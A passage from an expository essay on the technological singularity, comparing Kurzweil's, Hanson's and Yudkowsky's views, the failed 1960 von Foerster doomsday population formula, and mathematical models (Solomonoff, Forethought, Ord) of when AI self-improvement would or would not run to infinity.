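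Modis had a stronger argument when he said that an exponential has no knee. If a quantity starts at 1 and doubles every year, its curve on a ten-year chart reaches a tenth of its final height late in the seventh year and seems to take off there. On a twenty-year chart, the same curve seems to take off in the seventeenth year, and the seventh looks flat. The scale of the chart produces the bend. Kurzweil can still say that growth becomes important when it passes some fixed level, such as the power of a human brain, but then he is picking the date by that level rather than by the shape of the curve. The sequel's claim that the world entered "the sharply steepening part" in the early 2020s could be made about any period.

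### The milestone charts

Kurzweil's broadest evidence for acceleration is a set of charts of major events, from the origin of life to the World Wide Web. The charts plot how long ago each event happened against the time until the next one. On logarithmic scales the points form a fairly straight line, which he reads as continual acceleration, first in biology and then in technology.

In *Postscript Re: Ray Kurzweil*, the computer scientist Jaron Lanier (2001) asked whether such trends could predict anything or were a game of connect-the-dots with arbitrary milestones. In Edge's *One Half an Argument*, Kurzweil answered that adding more points made the trends clearer, and asked whether Lanier really thought that some calculating device from about 1901 gave better value than the devices of 2001. This answer settles the matter for computers, whose speed and price anyone can look up, but not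 for milestones, because there is no agreed way to measure whether the invention of printing was as important as the first flowering plants.

Kurzweil defends his milestones by saying that he combined fifteen lists from different sources, including the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* and the astronomer Carl Sagan, and found the same acceleration. Modis, who had collected much of this data and merged it into 28 main milestones, acknowledges its faults. Only twelve of the fifteen lists were independent. One list came without dates, so Modis supplied them, and another consisted of his own guesses. The sources also included a biology professor's class assignment.

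Modis's own dates show a deeper problem. He puts the wheel and writing 4,907 years before 2000, democracy 2,437, the industrial revolution 223, modern physics 100, and DNA and the transistor 50. Most milestones on his list fall roughly halfway between the one before and the year 2000. Intervals that keep halving add up to a fixed total, so the pattern leads to infinitely rapid change at the date from which the historian is counting. A historian with the same habits in 1900 would have found the climax in 1900. An acquaintance had told Modis that Facebook belonged on the list, and Modis himself raised the possibility that there has been no acceleration and that people simply remember fewer events the further back they look.

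Modis nevertheless used the milestones to test the two curves. He assumed that all 28 were equally important and that each brought more change the sooner the next one followed. Both curves fitted the past about equally well, but their forecasts differed widely. The exponential put the next five milestones in 2009, 2015, 2018, 2020 and 2021. The logistic put them in 2033, 2078, 2146, 2270 and 2515. Modis (2024) later reported in *Links between Entropy, Complexity, and the Technological Singularity* that none of the five milestones had appeared, and concluded that change was about to slow down.

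The missing milestones are stronger evidence against the charts than against Kurzweil's dates. Modis's exponential multiplies the amount of change at each milestone rather than each year, and the milestones crowd together so fast that it predicts infinite change by about 2023. Kurzweil doesn't predict infinite change, and he derives 2045 from the price of computing. It is also unclear who should decide what counts as a milestone. In *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change*, Modis suggests that the milestone due around 2033 could be a cluster of advances in AI, robotics, nanotechnology and bioengineering. A burst of progress in AI would therefore fit his slowing curve as well as Kurzweil's accelerating one.

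### Yudkowsky's three schools

By the mid-2000s people were using "Singularity" for Kurzweil's, Vinge's and Good's ideas, often in the same discussion. Yudkowsky (2007), in a post on the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's blog, separated them into three schools and gave each a modest core claim and a strong one.

| School | Core claim | Strong claim |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerating change (Kurzweil) | Technology feeds on itself, so the recent past is a poor guide to how much will change | Progress follows smooth curves, so people can date new technologies fairly precisely |
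| Event horizon (Vinge) | Minds smarter than human will make the future different in kind | Nobody less intelligent can predict anything about that future |
| Intelligence explosion (Good, Yudkowsky) | Smarter minds can make themselves smarter still | Each improvement triggers more than one further improvement of similar size, and ability surges until it meets physical limits |

Yudkowsky argued that the core claims support one another but the strong claims tend to conflict. Someone who extends today's computing trends to 2099, past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI, is predicting what the event horizon supposedly hides. They also assume that machines that think far faster than people will improve technology at the pace people set.

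The conflict with the event horizon holds only if the future is unpredictable in every respect, a position Vinge had already retreated from in his debate with Hanson. Yudkowsky gives the example of Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer. A person would have to play as well as Deep Blue to know where it would move, but a weak player can still predict that it will win. In the same way, people might forecast how powerful future machines will be without knowing what they will do.

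Kurzweil's view is harder to reconcile with the intelligence explosion. He expects machines to redesign themselves faster and faster, but he thinks this will just keep the existing trend going once progress becomes too quick for human minds. Yet if human thought has been holding progress back, replacing it with something thousands of times faster should push progress well above that trend. If something else has been holding it back, Kurzweil needs to say what it is and why it would give way at just the rate his formula requires. He also puts sixteen years between human-level AI and the Singularity, which is a long time if the explosion happens as Yudkowsky describes it.

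A sudden jump that let AI do AI research would test this disagreement. Kurzweil's theory implies that progress would soon return to the long-run curve, while the strong form of the intelligence explosion implies that progress would pull further and further ahead of it.

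## Past jumps in growth and the 1960 population formula

The record of computer prices behind Kurzweil's forecast covers little more than a century. Estimates of world population and economic output go back much further, and although the oldest are rough, they clearly show that growth has sped up enormously since prehistory. Hanson thinks it sped up in a few sudden jumps, with steady growth in between. Others see a single smooth curve rising to infinity, and in 1960 three researchers at the University of Illinois calculated that it would reach it on 13 November 2026.

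### Hanson's growth modes

*Economics Of The Singularity*, Hanson's 2008 article in IEEE Spectrum, defines a singularity as "an overwhelming departure from prior trends", followed by uneven and very rapid change. By this definition, at least two singularities have already happened, the arrival of farming and the industrial revolution.

In roughly two million years of hunting and gathering, the population grew from about 10,000 early humans to about 4 million modern ones. That is between eight and nine doublings, or about one every quarter of a million years. Farming and industry brought much shorter doubling times.

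| Era | Doubling time | Speed-up over the era before |
|---|---|---|
| Foraging | about 250,000 years | |
| Farming | about 900 years | about 250-fold |
| Industry | about 15 years | about 60-fold |
| Next era, if the pattern holds | three weeks to three months | 60-fold to 250-fold |

The last row is fifteen years divided by 60, which gives three months, and by 250, which gives about three weeks. Hanson gives "a week to a month", probably because he thought the industrial economy was still speeding up. *Next Big Thing* (Treder, 2005) quotes a passage in which he says the industrial doubling time is slowly approaching six years. Dividing six years by the same two numbers gives nine days to five weeks. The world economy hasn't sped up that way since. It took from 2000 to 2019 to double, according to *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (Roodman, 2020).

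Two past speed-ups are very little evidence to extrapolate from, and Hanson's estimate has changed. In *Long-Run Growth Trends*, a June 1998 post to an email list, he put the next doubling time at between one month and four years. In his more technical work, he writes that the pattern only "weakly suggests" a new era of very fast growth within a century.

Hanson's singularities were sudden only by the standards of their time. Farming took a few millennia to spread and industry a few centuries, in each case less time than the old economy took to double. The next transition could therefore last several years and still fit the pattern. Hanson calculates that if it were as gradual as the industrial revolution, the economy would be doubling every year within three years of the first noticeable change, and might grow a millionfold in the two years after that.

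Very few inventions change the growth rate. Hanson does not count fire, writing or computers among them, and sees no effect of any single technology on world output between 1950 and 2003. Mining, transport and farming are each such a small part of a rich economy that even a very large improvement in one of them does little for the economy as a whole. Human labour is the exception, since wages make up about two thirds of income in rich countries. Machines that could replace it would also be much quicker to produce than new workers, who take decades to raise and train.

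Hanson pictures human tasks as a landscape and machine ability as a rising sea, which covers each task once machines can do it better or more cheaply than people. If many tasks lie at about the same height, a small rise in the sea covers them all. The jump from 20% to 80% of professional tasks could happen this way. Hanson would call this a singularity if the world economy then moved to a much faster growth rate. He doesn't require superhuman intelligence, and argues in the IEEE Spectrum article that machines able to do most important mental tasks as well as people would probably be enough.

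The tasks that the system still fails could prevent this. Hanson notes that most tasks are complements, meaning that doing one better makes it more valuable to do the others well. If every product required all the tasks in fixed proportions, and people still did a fifth of the work at their old speed, moving everyone to that fifth could raise output at most fivefold. People would be much richer, but growth would then return to its old rate. The jump in AI ability would have raised output once, without causing a singularity in Hanson's sense.

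### Infinity on Friday the 13th

The physicist Heinz von Foerster and two of his students, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot, published their calculation in the journal *Science* as *Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026*. Biologists usually assume that crowding slows growth, as it does for fruit flies in a milk bottle, whose numbers follow an S-shaped curve. Von Foerster and his students suggested that because people can communicate and cooperate, a larger human population might cope better with nature and so grow faster.

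Roodman writes their equation as dN/dt = sN^(1+B), where N is the population and s is a constant. If B is zero, growth is exponential. If B is greater than zero, the population becomes infinite at a definite date. The three researchers fitted the curve to 24 estimates of world population between the time of Christ and 1958, and B came out very close to 1. The growth rate was therefore roughly proportional to the population, so each doubling took about half as long as the one before. Their formula, with N in billions and t as the year, is

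N = 179 / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

The estimates typically differed from the curve by about 7%. The date when the population would become infinite had a margin of error of five and a half years either way, and von Foerster chose the day partly as a joke. According to a *Science* report reposted on Slashdot as *A 1960 Paper Published In Science Predicts World Will End Next Month* (2026), he looked for a suitable date near the middle of the range and found a Friday the 13th, which was also his birthday.

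The formula gives 2.8 billion people for November 1960, when the true figure was about 3 billion. This is an easy test, because the fit included estimates up to 1958. A harder test is the population on 11 July 1987, when it passed 5 billion according to BRF's *Weltbevölkerungstag*. For that date, 39.3 years before doomsday, the formula gives 4.7 billion, so a 27-year-old forecast was only 6% too low. That year, the cybernetics scholar Stuart Umpleby published a note in *Science* titled *World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule*.

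The formula predicted an infinite population on 13 November 2026, when the actual population was a little over 8 billion. Its predicted population had passed 8 billion in late 2003 and 25 billion before 2020.

Demographers had seen at once that the formula would have to fail, because the population could not double in less than the nine months a baby takes to develop. Under the formula, a doubling takes about half the time remaining, so the doubling time drops below nine months in the middle of 2025, when the predicted population is about 120 billion. The public health expert Harold Dorn predicted in 1962 that the forecast would set a record "for the short length of time required to demonstrate its unreliability", but it did well for another thirty years.

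### More people, more ideas

In 1993, the economist Michael Kremer offered a fuller explanation for this kind of growth, adapting an earlier model by the demographer Ronald Lee. He combined two older ideas. The first is that more people produce more inventions. If everyone has the same chance of thinking of something useful, and everyone can use each invention, then twice as many people improve technology twice as fast. The second, from Thomas Malthus, is that better technology in a poor farming society produces more food, so more children survive, until there are so many people that each is as poor as before.

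A simple version of the model shows how these two ideas lead to a hyperbola. Output is A × N^α, where A is the level of technology and N is the population. Because land is fixed, each extra worker adds less output than the last, so α is below 1. Output per person is then A / N^(1−α). Malthus's mechanism keeps this at subsistence level, so N^(1−α) rises in proportion to A, and the population grows 1/(1−α) times as fast as technology. Technology grows at a rate gN, where g measures how inventive people are. The population's growth rate is therefore gN/(1−α), which is proportional to N, as in the 1960 formula.

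For example, if α is one half, the population grows twice as fast as technology. When technology improves by 0.1% a year, the population grows by 0.2%. Once the population has doubled, technology improves by 0.2% a year and the population grows by 0.4%.

Both halves of the loop are necessary. With a fixed number of people, technology would grow exponentially and never become infinite, while the population would rise to the subsistence limit and stop if technology were fixed. Kendiukhov (2020), in *A Finite-Time Technological Singularity Model With Artificial Intelligence Self-Improvement*, likewise observes that factors in Kremer's model can together produce a finite-time singularity that they could not produce separately.

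### Why the curve bent

The loop depends on people using extra output to raise more children. They still did so in the mid-twentieth century, when medicine, sanitation and better food supplies had cut death rates in much of the world and birth rates remained high. Birth rates then began to fall, and Kendiukhov puts the end of hyperbolic population growth at about 1970.

This change happened because people chose to have fewer children, not because of hunger or a lack of space. The mathematical biologist Joel Cohen told Gibbs (2026), in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*, that von Foerster had not allowed for this choice. Economists have several explanations for it. In one family of models, better technology makes education more valuable, so parents have fewer children and spend more on each. Technology, which had let the population grow, then starts to slow that growth.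 Income per person can rise permanently, because population growth no longer uses up every gain.

Rocha (2026), in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation*, argues that von Foerster never believed in the doomsday and expected some limit or control to prevent it. The 1960 paper proposed a "peoplo-stat", a kind of thermostat for population, and estimated that holding the population steady would require roughly halving the birth rate. The birth rate is now slightly less than half its 1960 level, as the historian Alan MacEachern reports in Mapping Ignorance's *Friday 13 November 2026 will be doomsday* (2026). The United Nations expects the population to peak near 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s and then slowly decline, according to Space Daily's *We often assume humanity will keep multiplying* (2026).

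The change took a long time to show in the population totals. MacEachern dates the first shortfall to around 1993. Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, finds the population still ahead of the formula in 1994, and *End of the world in 2026?* puts the departure around 2000. All three dates come more than twenty years after the loop had weakened. The population had been ahead of the curve, so it could grow too slowly for years before it fell behind. Anyone who checked only the totals in 1987 would have thought the formula was working. The growth rate would have been a better guide. By 2020 the formula required growth of about 14% a year, and the actual rate was about 1%.

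### Steps or a smooth curve

Hanson and the people who fit hyperbolas use much the same evidence. *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson, 1998) starts from the economist Brad De Long's history of world output and finds that three exponential modes, for hunting, farming and industry, describe it reasonably well. Roodman plots world output against the years left until 2050, with both axes logarithmic. A hyperbola becomes a straight line on such a chart, and the data lie so close to a straight line that the agricultural and industrial revolutions look like "gentle undulations".

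Large differences can be hard to see on a chart of this kind. The period from 10,000 to 1,000 years before 2050 has the same width as the period from 1,000 to 100, and a twofold error in the population barely shows on a scale that covers many powers of ten. For a million years ago, the 1960 formula and Hanson's steady foraging growth both imply about 200,000 people. For ten thousand years ago, when farming began, the formula gives nearly 20 million and Hanson gives 4 million. That fivefold gap ought to count against the formula, but without a census from that time, the population can only be estimated. The oldest part of De Long's series also relies on population estimates, which Hanson replaced with more recent ones before fitting his curves.

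Growth within a single era would be a better test. If Hanson is right, the doubling time stayed near 900 years throughout the age of farming. The 1960 formula implies that it shrank from about 3,500 years in 5000 BCE to 1,000 in the year 1 and 260 in 1500. In *The Math of Human Population Growth and CO2 Emissions*, Yakovenko used data from 10,000 BCE to 2023 and found a pattern between the two. Growth was exponential at first, then gradually accelerated, and became hyperbolic only around 1700, with an extrapolated singularity in 2030. In the exponential phase, the population doubled about every 2,100 years, which is less than half Hanson's growth rate for the farming era. If the growth rate itself is this uncertain, it is very hard to tell whether it was rising.

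Modern records are better, and they suggest steady growth within the industrial era. Output per person in the United States has grown by about 1.7% a year since 1820. Roodman finds this puzzling because standard economic theory explains accelerating growth more easily than constant growth. Philippon (2023), in *Additive Growth*, rejects both exponential and hyperbolic growth. He finds that productivity, the output from a given amount of labour and capital, rises by equal amounts instead of equal percentages, and that these amounts increased around 1650, 1830 and 1930. Growth would then still have changed in steps, but much gentler ones than Hanson's.

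The two readings also become more alike the further one extends them, because steps that keep coming faster approximate a hyperbola over a long enough period. Hanson counts seven doublings in the farming era, over about 6,300 years, and ten so far in the industrial era, over 150 years. If the next era had ten doublings of a month each, it would last less than a year. If every era were that much shorter than the last, infinitely many would fit into a finite time. Roodman notes that such a series would end in a singularity in the mathematical sense.

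The two accounts still differ over what should happen before the next jump. If growth follows the hyperbola, it should be visibly accelerating now, but under Hanson's account it can stay steady until shortly before a new era begins. World output took nineteen years to double after 2000, which fits steady growth better. It is also consistent with output having followed a hyperbola and then fallen below it, as population did.

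Roodman's statistical model allows for random shocks such as epidemics. When fitted to world output since 10,000 BCE, it gives a median date of 2047 for output becoming infinite, and a chance of only about 1 in 10^69 that this never happens. These figures assume that the equation will continue to hold, which the population equation did not. Roodman doesn't expect output to become infinite, but he takes the result as a sign that the world economy may be less stable than the last two centuries suggest, and that output might increase greatly, most plausibly because of AI, or collapse.

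A good fit to the population data is little evidence that a formula's doomsday date is right. *End of the world in 2026?* reports that a formula with doomsday around 2100 also fits reasonably well, and a follow-up, *Verhulst correction to Doomsday model*, reports a reasonable fit for a version with a ceiling, in which doomsday never comes.

### From people to machines

The physicists Anders Johansen and Didier Sornette, whom Kendiukhov quotes, treat a singularity in a fitted curve as a sign that the system is about to change abruptly. World population growth did change before 2026, but it slowed gradually. If a curve fitted to AI ability reached infinity in 2030, that would likewise be a reason to expect the trend to break by then, but it would not show whether the break would be an upheaval or a slowdown.

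The causes that slowed population growth would not slow the growth of AI. A company that owns a useful AI system can run more copies whenever it has the computers for them, and will want to as long as the copies earn at least what they cost. Alexander (2019), in *1960*, argues that the old loop broke because extra wealth stopped producing extra people, and therefore extra researchers. AI might restore the loop by letting people turn money into researchers directly. This is a good reason not to treat the failed 1960 forecast as evidence that AI will level off too. But the new loop could also fail, because it needs chips and electricity as well as money, and research problems that don't get harder faster than the number of researchers grows.

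The economist Javier Birchenall, writing in *Science* in October 2026, called the failed formula a cautionary tale about extrapolating from exceptional circumstances. Extrapolating from a steady trend can also fail. A forecaster in 1800 who assumed that the population would keep growing at its past rate would have been badly wrong for the next century and a half, and the hyperbola would have been much more accurate.

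Growth can be large before it levels off. The world's population has nearly tripled since von Foerster's paper appeared, and it is still growing. AI ability could likewise stop following a hyperbolic curve long before the curve reaches infinity and still end up far above human ability.

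## When self-improvement would run to infinity

The population formula ran to infinity because more people had more ideas, and better ideas made it possible to feed more people. Computers could form a similar loop. Suppose AI systems do all the research needed to double computing speed, and the first doubling takes two years. The AI systems then run twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that takes six months, and so on. Infinitely many doublings would fit into four years, and computing speed would then be infinite.

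The example simplifies an older model by the AI pioneer Ray Solomonoff. *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (1985) assumes that the price of computing halves every four years while people do the research. Money spent on AI adds artificial computer scientists to the human ones, and twice as many scientists halve the price in half the time. If the yearly budget can buy the equivalent of the whole human computer science community at the starting price, the number of scientists becomes infinite after about 4½ years. With a tenth of that budget, this takes 11 years, and with a hundredth, it takes 21½.

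Solomonoff didn't expect a real infinity. He wrote that when one turns up in science, it usually means the equations are breaking down near that point. But he thought it very likely that the scientific community would grow at least a hundredfold in the 11-year case. He compared the effect to receiving a century of advances in one year, from relativity and aeroplanes to lasers and large computers.

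In the simplified example, the tenth doubling takes less than a day and a half, and the thirtieth takes about a tenth of a second. Nobody could design, manufacture and install new chips that quickly. Suppose instead that each round of research takes at least six months. The doublings then finish after 2, 3, 3½ and 4 years, so at year 4 computers are only sixteen times as fast as at the start. From then on they double every six months, which is exponential growth. A shorter minimum would allow a larger gain by year 4, but the gain would still be finite.

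| Shortest possible round | Gain by the end of year 4 | Further gain during year 5 |
|---|---|---|
| No minimum | infinite | none |
| Six months | 16-fold | 4-fold |
| One month | 64-fold | 4,096-fold |
| One day | 2,048-fold | about 10¹¹⁰-fold |

The last figure is far larger than the number of atoms in the observable universe, so something else would have to stop the growth first. Growth can be impossible to sustain even if it isn't heading for infinity.

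### The exponent and the returns to research

Modellers usually describe self-improvement with a more general equation:

dA/dt = kA^r

Here A is AI ability, dA/dt is the rate at which it improves, and k is a constant. The exponent r determines how much a gain in ability speeds up further improvement.

| r | Effect of doubling ability on the rate of improvement | Growth |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | linear |
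| ½ | 41% faster | with the square of time |
| 1 | twice as fast | exponential |
| 2 | four times as fast | hyperbolic |

Whenever r is above 1, the curve reaches infinity at a definite date. If A starts at 1 and k is 1 per year, this takes 1/(r − 1) years, or one year when r is 2, ten years when r is 1.1 and a hundred years when r is 1.01. The 1960 population formula roughly corresponds to an r of 2.

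Ability eventually reaches infinity only if r is above 1, but nobody can measure AI ability precisely enough to tell whether r is slightly below 1, exactly 1 or slightly above it. After five years, ability has grown 131-fold if r is 0.99, 148-fold if r is 1 and 169-fold if r is 1.01. In the last case, it reaches infinity 95 years later.

Economists derive r from the returns to research. In a standard model by the economist Charles Jones, researchers get in one another's way, so doubling their number less than doubles their output, and ideas become harder to find as the easy ones run out. Tom Davidson and colleagues applied this model to AI in 2026, with A as the efficiency of the software. When software becomes twice as efficient, the same computers can run twice as many artificial researchers.

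For example, suppose that doubling the number of researchers raises their output by 62%, and that after each doubling of software efficiency, the same effort yields a percentage gain only 71% as large. Multiplying the two effects gives 1.15, so growth gets 15% faster with every doubling. Here r is 1.2, and the curve reaches infinity. If ideas ran out faster and the same effort yielded a gain only 54% as large, growth would get 13% slower with every doubling, r would be 0.8, and the curve would never reach infinity. In both cases the artificial researchers become more numerous but no cleverer, so the model leaves out the increase in intelligence that Good had in mind.

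Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, illustrates the same contest with an imaginary AI that writes one research paper a month. Two papers double the software's efficiency, so after two months there are two AIs. If the next doubling takes six papers, the two AIs need three months to write them, and the doubling after that takes 4½ months, so progress keeps slowing. If the next doubling takes only three papers, the two AIs need 1½ months. Each doubling then takes three quarters as long as the one before, and the number of AIs in the model reaches infinity eight months after the start. The outcome depends on whether each doubling needs more or less than twice as many papers as the last.

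Forethought measures this by counting how many times software efficiency doubles each time the total research on it doubles. Efficiency runs to infinity if this count is above 1. In the simplest case, where researchers don't get in one another's way, the exponent r equals 2 − 1/count. A count of 2 gives an r of 1.5, and a count of ½ gives an r of 0, which is linear growth.

Researchers can estimate the number from past progress. The typical computer algorithm improved by about 28% a year over several decades, while the number of people working on software in the United States grew by about 7% a year, which suggests a value of 4. The research group Epoch AI made more careful estimates for particular fields, with central figures of 0.8 for computer chess and 1.4 for image recognition, the latter with a plausible range of 0.8 to 2.4. Forethought settled on a range of 1 to 4 for AI software in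 general. It lowered this to between ½ and 2 for a world in which AI companies stopped adding computers, because growing computing power had helped earlier researchers test their ideas.

That final range includes everything from linear growth to a curve that reaches infinity. The forum post *the software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* also describes the evidence for increasing returns as suggestive but highly uncertain, because the data are weak and the models are badly specified. It recommends targeted experiments, which would be most useful for estimating the effect of fixed computing power, because the historical record contains no long period without hardware growth.

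Progress could still be fast with a value below 1. Forethought considers a case in which the first doubling after full automation takes a month and the value is 0.7. Each doubling takes 35% longer than the last, but software becomes about thirty times as capable in under a year.

### Faster than exponential, but never infinite

If the rate of improvement is kA^r, all growth faster than exponential reaches infinity at a definite date. In his August 2026 paper, *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord shows that this result depends on the choice of formula. He lets the rate be any function of ability, f(A), and asks how long ability would take to reach infinity.

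The time needed for each small gain in ability is the size of the gain divided by f(A), the rate of improvement at ability level A. Adding up these times gives the integral of 1/f(A) from the starting level to infinity. If the integral is finite, ability becomes infinite at a definite date. Ord calls the requirement that the integral be finite the blow-up condition, and it applies as long as the rate stays positive.

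Suppose that ability, A, starts at 1 and improves at a rate of A² a year. It takes about eleven months to reach 10, another 33 days to reach 100 and just over three more days to reach 1,000. All further tenfold gains together take less than nine hours, so ability becomes infinite after exactly one year. If ability improves at a rate of A instead, every tenfold gain takes 2.3 years, so ability keeps growing but never becomes infinite in a finite time.

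A rate of A log A lies between these two cases. The number of zeros in the ability figure then doubles about every eight months, so ability rises from 10 to 100, then to 10,000, then to 100 million. This is Kurzweil's double exponential growth, which never reaches infinity. Kendiukhov had already found the same result in 2020.

Ord suggests that such growth might occur if each artificial researcher becomes slightly more productive as the others make more discoveries to build on. With A researchers, each one's contribution might then be proportional to log A, and the total to A log A. He concedes that this would happen only under narrow conditions. Even mild crowding, or a slight shortage of easy ideas, would push growth below this level. This kind of growth would have little practical importance if improvement were really continuous.

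### Improvement in rounds

But self-improvement happens in steps, because an AI system has to finish designing and training its successor before the successor can do any research. Ord compares this to the howl from a microphone placed near a loudspeaker. The sound has to travel back to the microphone before the system can amplify it again, so if the two are thirty metres apart, the volume rises in steps of about a tenth of a second. In AI research, a step can take months or years.

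If improvement arrives in yearly rounds instead of continuously, ability never becomes infinite. Suppose ability, A, starts at 1 and improves at a rate of A² a year. Continuous growth makes it infinite after one year. With yearly rounds, it only doubles in the first year, then reaches 6, 42, 1,806 and 3,263,442 over the next four. Growth soon becomes very fast, but each round adds a finite amount, and only a finite number of rounds fit into any number of years.

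For ability to become infinite, the rounds themselves must get shorter. Ord calls the length of a round the generation time, a term from the study of populations and epidemics. His theorem gives two conditions for a finite-time singularity, and growth has to meet both:

- The generation times add up to a finite total, so that infinitely many rounds fit into a finite time. Ord calls this the Zeno condition, after the Greek philosopher who divided a journey into infinitely many parts.
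- The gains add up to more than any finite amount.

If the generation times have no finite total, only finitely many rounds of improvement finish by any given date, so the total gain by then is finite. If the gains have a finite total, ability never rises above a fixed limit, however many rounds take place. If the generation times have a finite total and the gains do not, infinitely many rounds finish by a definite date, and ability passes every finite level before then.

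Infinitely many rounds fit into a finite time only if they get shorter fast enough. If they last a year, half a year, a third of a year, a quarter and so on, their total length has no limit. A system would complete 12,366 rounds in ten years and about 10⁴³ in a century, but it would never complete infinitely many in a finite time. If each round takes half as long as the last, as in the four-year example, the total is finite.

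Ord uses two examples to show how little the size of the gains matters. In the first, the rounds of self-improvement take 1, ½, ⅓ and ¼ years and so on, and each round multiplies ability by 2 to the power of its current level, but ability never becomes infinite. In the second, the rounds shorten very slightly faster, with round n taking 1/n^1.01 years, and ability becomes infinite even though the rounds add only 1, ½, ⅓ and ¼ points and so on.

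If both systems start at 1, the first system's score is 620 digits long after just over two years. The second gains only about 500 points in its first century, then reaches infinity within the next seven months. People living alongside them would have far more reason to worry about the first, although only the second has a singularity in the mathematical sense.

### One jump is one stair

On a graph, improvement in rounds looks like a staircase. Ability stays level while the next system is in development and rises when it is ready. A sudden jump, such as the rise from 20 to 80, is one stair. Any finite number of stairs leads to a finite height, so a single jump would not make a finite-time singularity. That would take infinitely many jumps before a fixed date.

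The size of a jump doesn't determine how soon the next one will come. Suppose the system in the example took two months to build, from March to May. If its successor took one month, the next two weeks and so on, the series would reach infinity in July. If every round took two months, there would be no such date, even if each jump were larger than the last. This second series would still be a runaway, because each advance would make the next one larger. A jump could therefore be part of a runaway that never reaches infinity, and Ord thinks this kind is more likely.

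Shrinking doubling times are therefore also not a reliable sign of a coming infinity. If yearly rounds multiply ability by 2, then 4, then 16, then 256, the average doubling time falls from twelve months to six, three and 1½, halving every time as in the four-year example. But after four years ability has grown 32,768-fold, which is still finite. Ord gives a gentler case in which ability grows by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the one after. Many economic models would treat this as hyperbolic growth, but if the growth rate kept rising by ten percentage points a month, ability would never reach infinity. He suggests that governments might require AI companies to report their generation times, which would be more informative than doubling times.

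Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari (2025), in *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity*, are more hopeful about finding early signs. They propose estimating the exponent from records of computing power, energy use and test scores. If it stays above 1, they can calculate the latest date at which growth would reach infinity. But whether that happens depends on how improvement behaves at every level of ability, including levels no AI has reached, so an exponent of 1.3 this year would be some evidence of a coming explosion but could not confirm it. Their approach is more useful for ruling an explosion out, because a company that knows how much electricity its data centres can draw may be able to show that growth must slow down.

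Jafari and colleagues also count a second kind of event as a singularity, in which ability stays finite but its rate of improvement becomes infinite. Their definition applies to a process that speeds up without limit as it approaches a critical level of ability. A jump between one release and the next need not involve such a process, even if the jump is perfectly vertical.

### How short a round can get

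Self-improvement would run to infinity only if generation times approached zero, which Ord thinks is highly unlikely. Self-improvement can work through loops of very different lengths. Designing a successor to today's most advanced chipmaking machines could take decades, and designing a better training process takes months. An AI can rewrite its own scaffolding, the software that gives it instructions and tools, in seconds. The fastest loops improve only a small part of the system, so they would probably run out of useful changes unless the slower loops kept producing better models and chips.

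Forethought considers training time less of an obstacle. If researchers made training thirty times more efficient, they could use part of the gain to make each run three times shorter and the rest to train a model with ten times the resources. Repeating this would shorten training runs towards zero. This is a plausible argument that training need not prevent a dramatic acceleration, but a weaker argument that self-improvement could run to infinity. A run that began at two months and became three times shorter in every round would take about a second after fourteen rounds. After 27 rounds, it would have to finish in less time than light takes to cross a large data centre.

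On Ord's account, AI ability would first grow exponentially at the pace of human research. As AI took over more of the work, each round of improvement would take less time, and growth would become faster than exponential. Once the rounds could not get any shorter, growth would be exponential again, now at machine speed, provided that each round still improved ability by the same percentage. Growth would later level off as ability neared a ceiling.

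Ord isn't sure that anyone working on these models believes ability will really become infinite. Kendiukhov, whose model includes an infinity, says AI cannot reach it in practice. Modellers disagree about how far ability would rise before the equation stopped working.

In a July 2026 interview with the podcaster Robert Wiblin, Ord said that self-improvement probably won't set off an intelligence explosion, though he didn't rule one out. He doesn't find this especially reassuring, because even if AI only made research ten times faster, without changing the shape of the curve of progress, the world would get a decade of progress every year.

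### Choosing a scale for intelligence

All these equations treat A as a number, but researchers disagree about what intelligence is, how to measure it, and how much weight to give different skills. Even if they could rank every AI system from least to most intelligent, they would still have to decide how far apart the systems were.

In chess, for example, a player whose Elo rating is 400 points above an opponent's should score about ten points for every one the opponent scores. With a lead of 800 points, the ratio is about a hundred to one. A chess program that gains 400 points every decade is therefore improving at a steady rate by its Elo rating but exponentially by its odds of beating a fixed opponent, and neither scale is obviously the right one.

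The choice of scale also affects the exponent r. If A grows exponentially, r is 1, but on a scale that records the logarithm of A, the same progress is a straight line and r is 0. Jafari and colleagues say their exponent doesn't depend on such rescaling of the test results, but this example shows that it can.

Whether growth reaches infinity depends less on the choice of scale. If a quantity becomes infinite on a certain date, so does its logarithm, and people who prefer different scales can still agree on the date. But this holds only if neither scale has an upper limit. Suppose the system in the example fails 20% of its tasks in May, and its failure rate then falls by five percentage points a month until it reaches zero in September. The average number of tasks per failure rises along a hyperbola, from 5 in May to 10 in July, 20 in August and infinity in September. Over the same period,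 the percentage of tasks it completes successfully rises by five points a month, from 80 to 100.

Ord borrows a distinction from physics between real singularities and those produced by the choice of coordinates. Karl Schwarzschild's 1916 equations for a black hole contained a singularity at the event horizon, and physicists took decades to establish that it came only from his coordinates. The infinity in September similarly comes from counting tasks per failure, and it means only that the system has stopped making mistakes on one set of tasks.

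A widely used measure of AI progress has a similar weakness. The evaluation group METR estimates the length of task, in human working time, that an AI system can complete with a 50% success rate. If this length became infinite, the system could do tasks of any length, but only of the kinds in the test. It might still learn more slowly than a person or lack creativity, because the test doesn't measure those abilities.

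The same problem affects Kendiukhov's distinction between a weak singularity, in which machine intelligence exceeds human intelligence, and a strong one, in which it becomes infinite in finite time. He argues that a strong singularity guarantees every other kind. That would be true if A measured intelligence itself, but in his worked example A is the speed of computer processors. Ord points out that even unlimited computing power might not make an AI good at tasks whose results are hard to grade automatically, so processor speed could become infinite while the AI remained worse than people at some kinds of thinking. A jump that took AI above human intelligence would be a weak singularity even if AI never improved again.

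## Self-improvement with a ceiling

A small change to the equation for runaway growth removes the infinity. If ability A starts at 1 and improves at a rate of A² a year, it becomes infinite after exactly one year. One more factor gives it a ceiling, K:

dA/dt = A²(1 − A/K)

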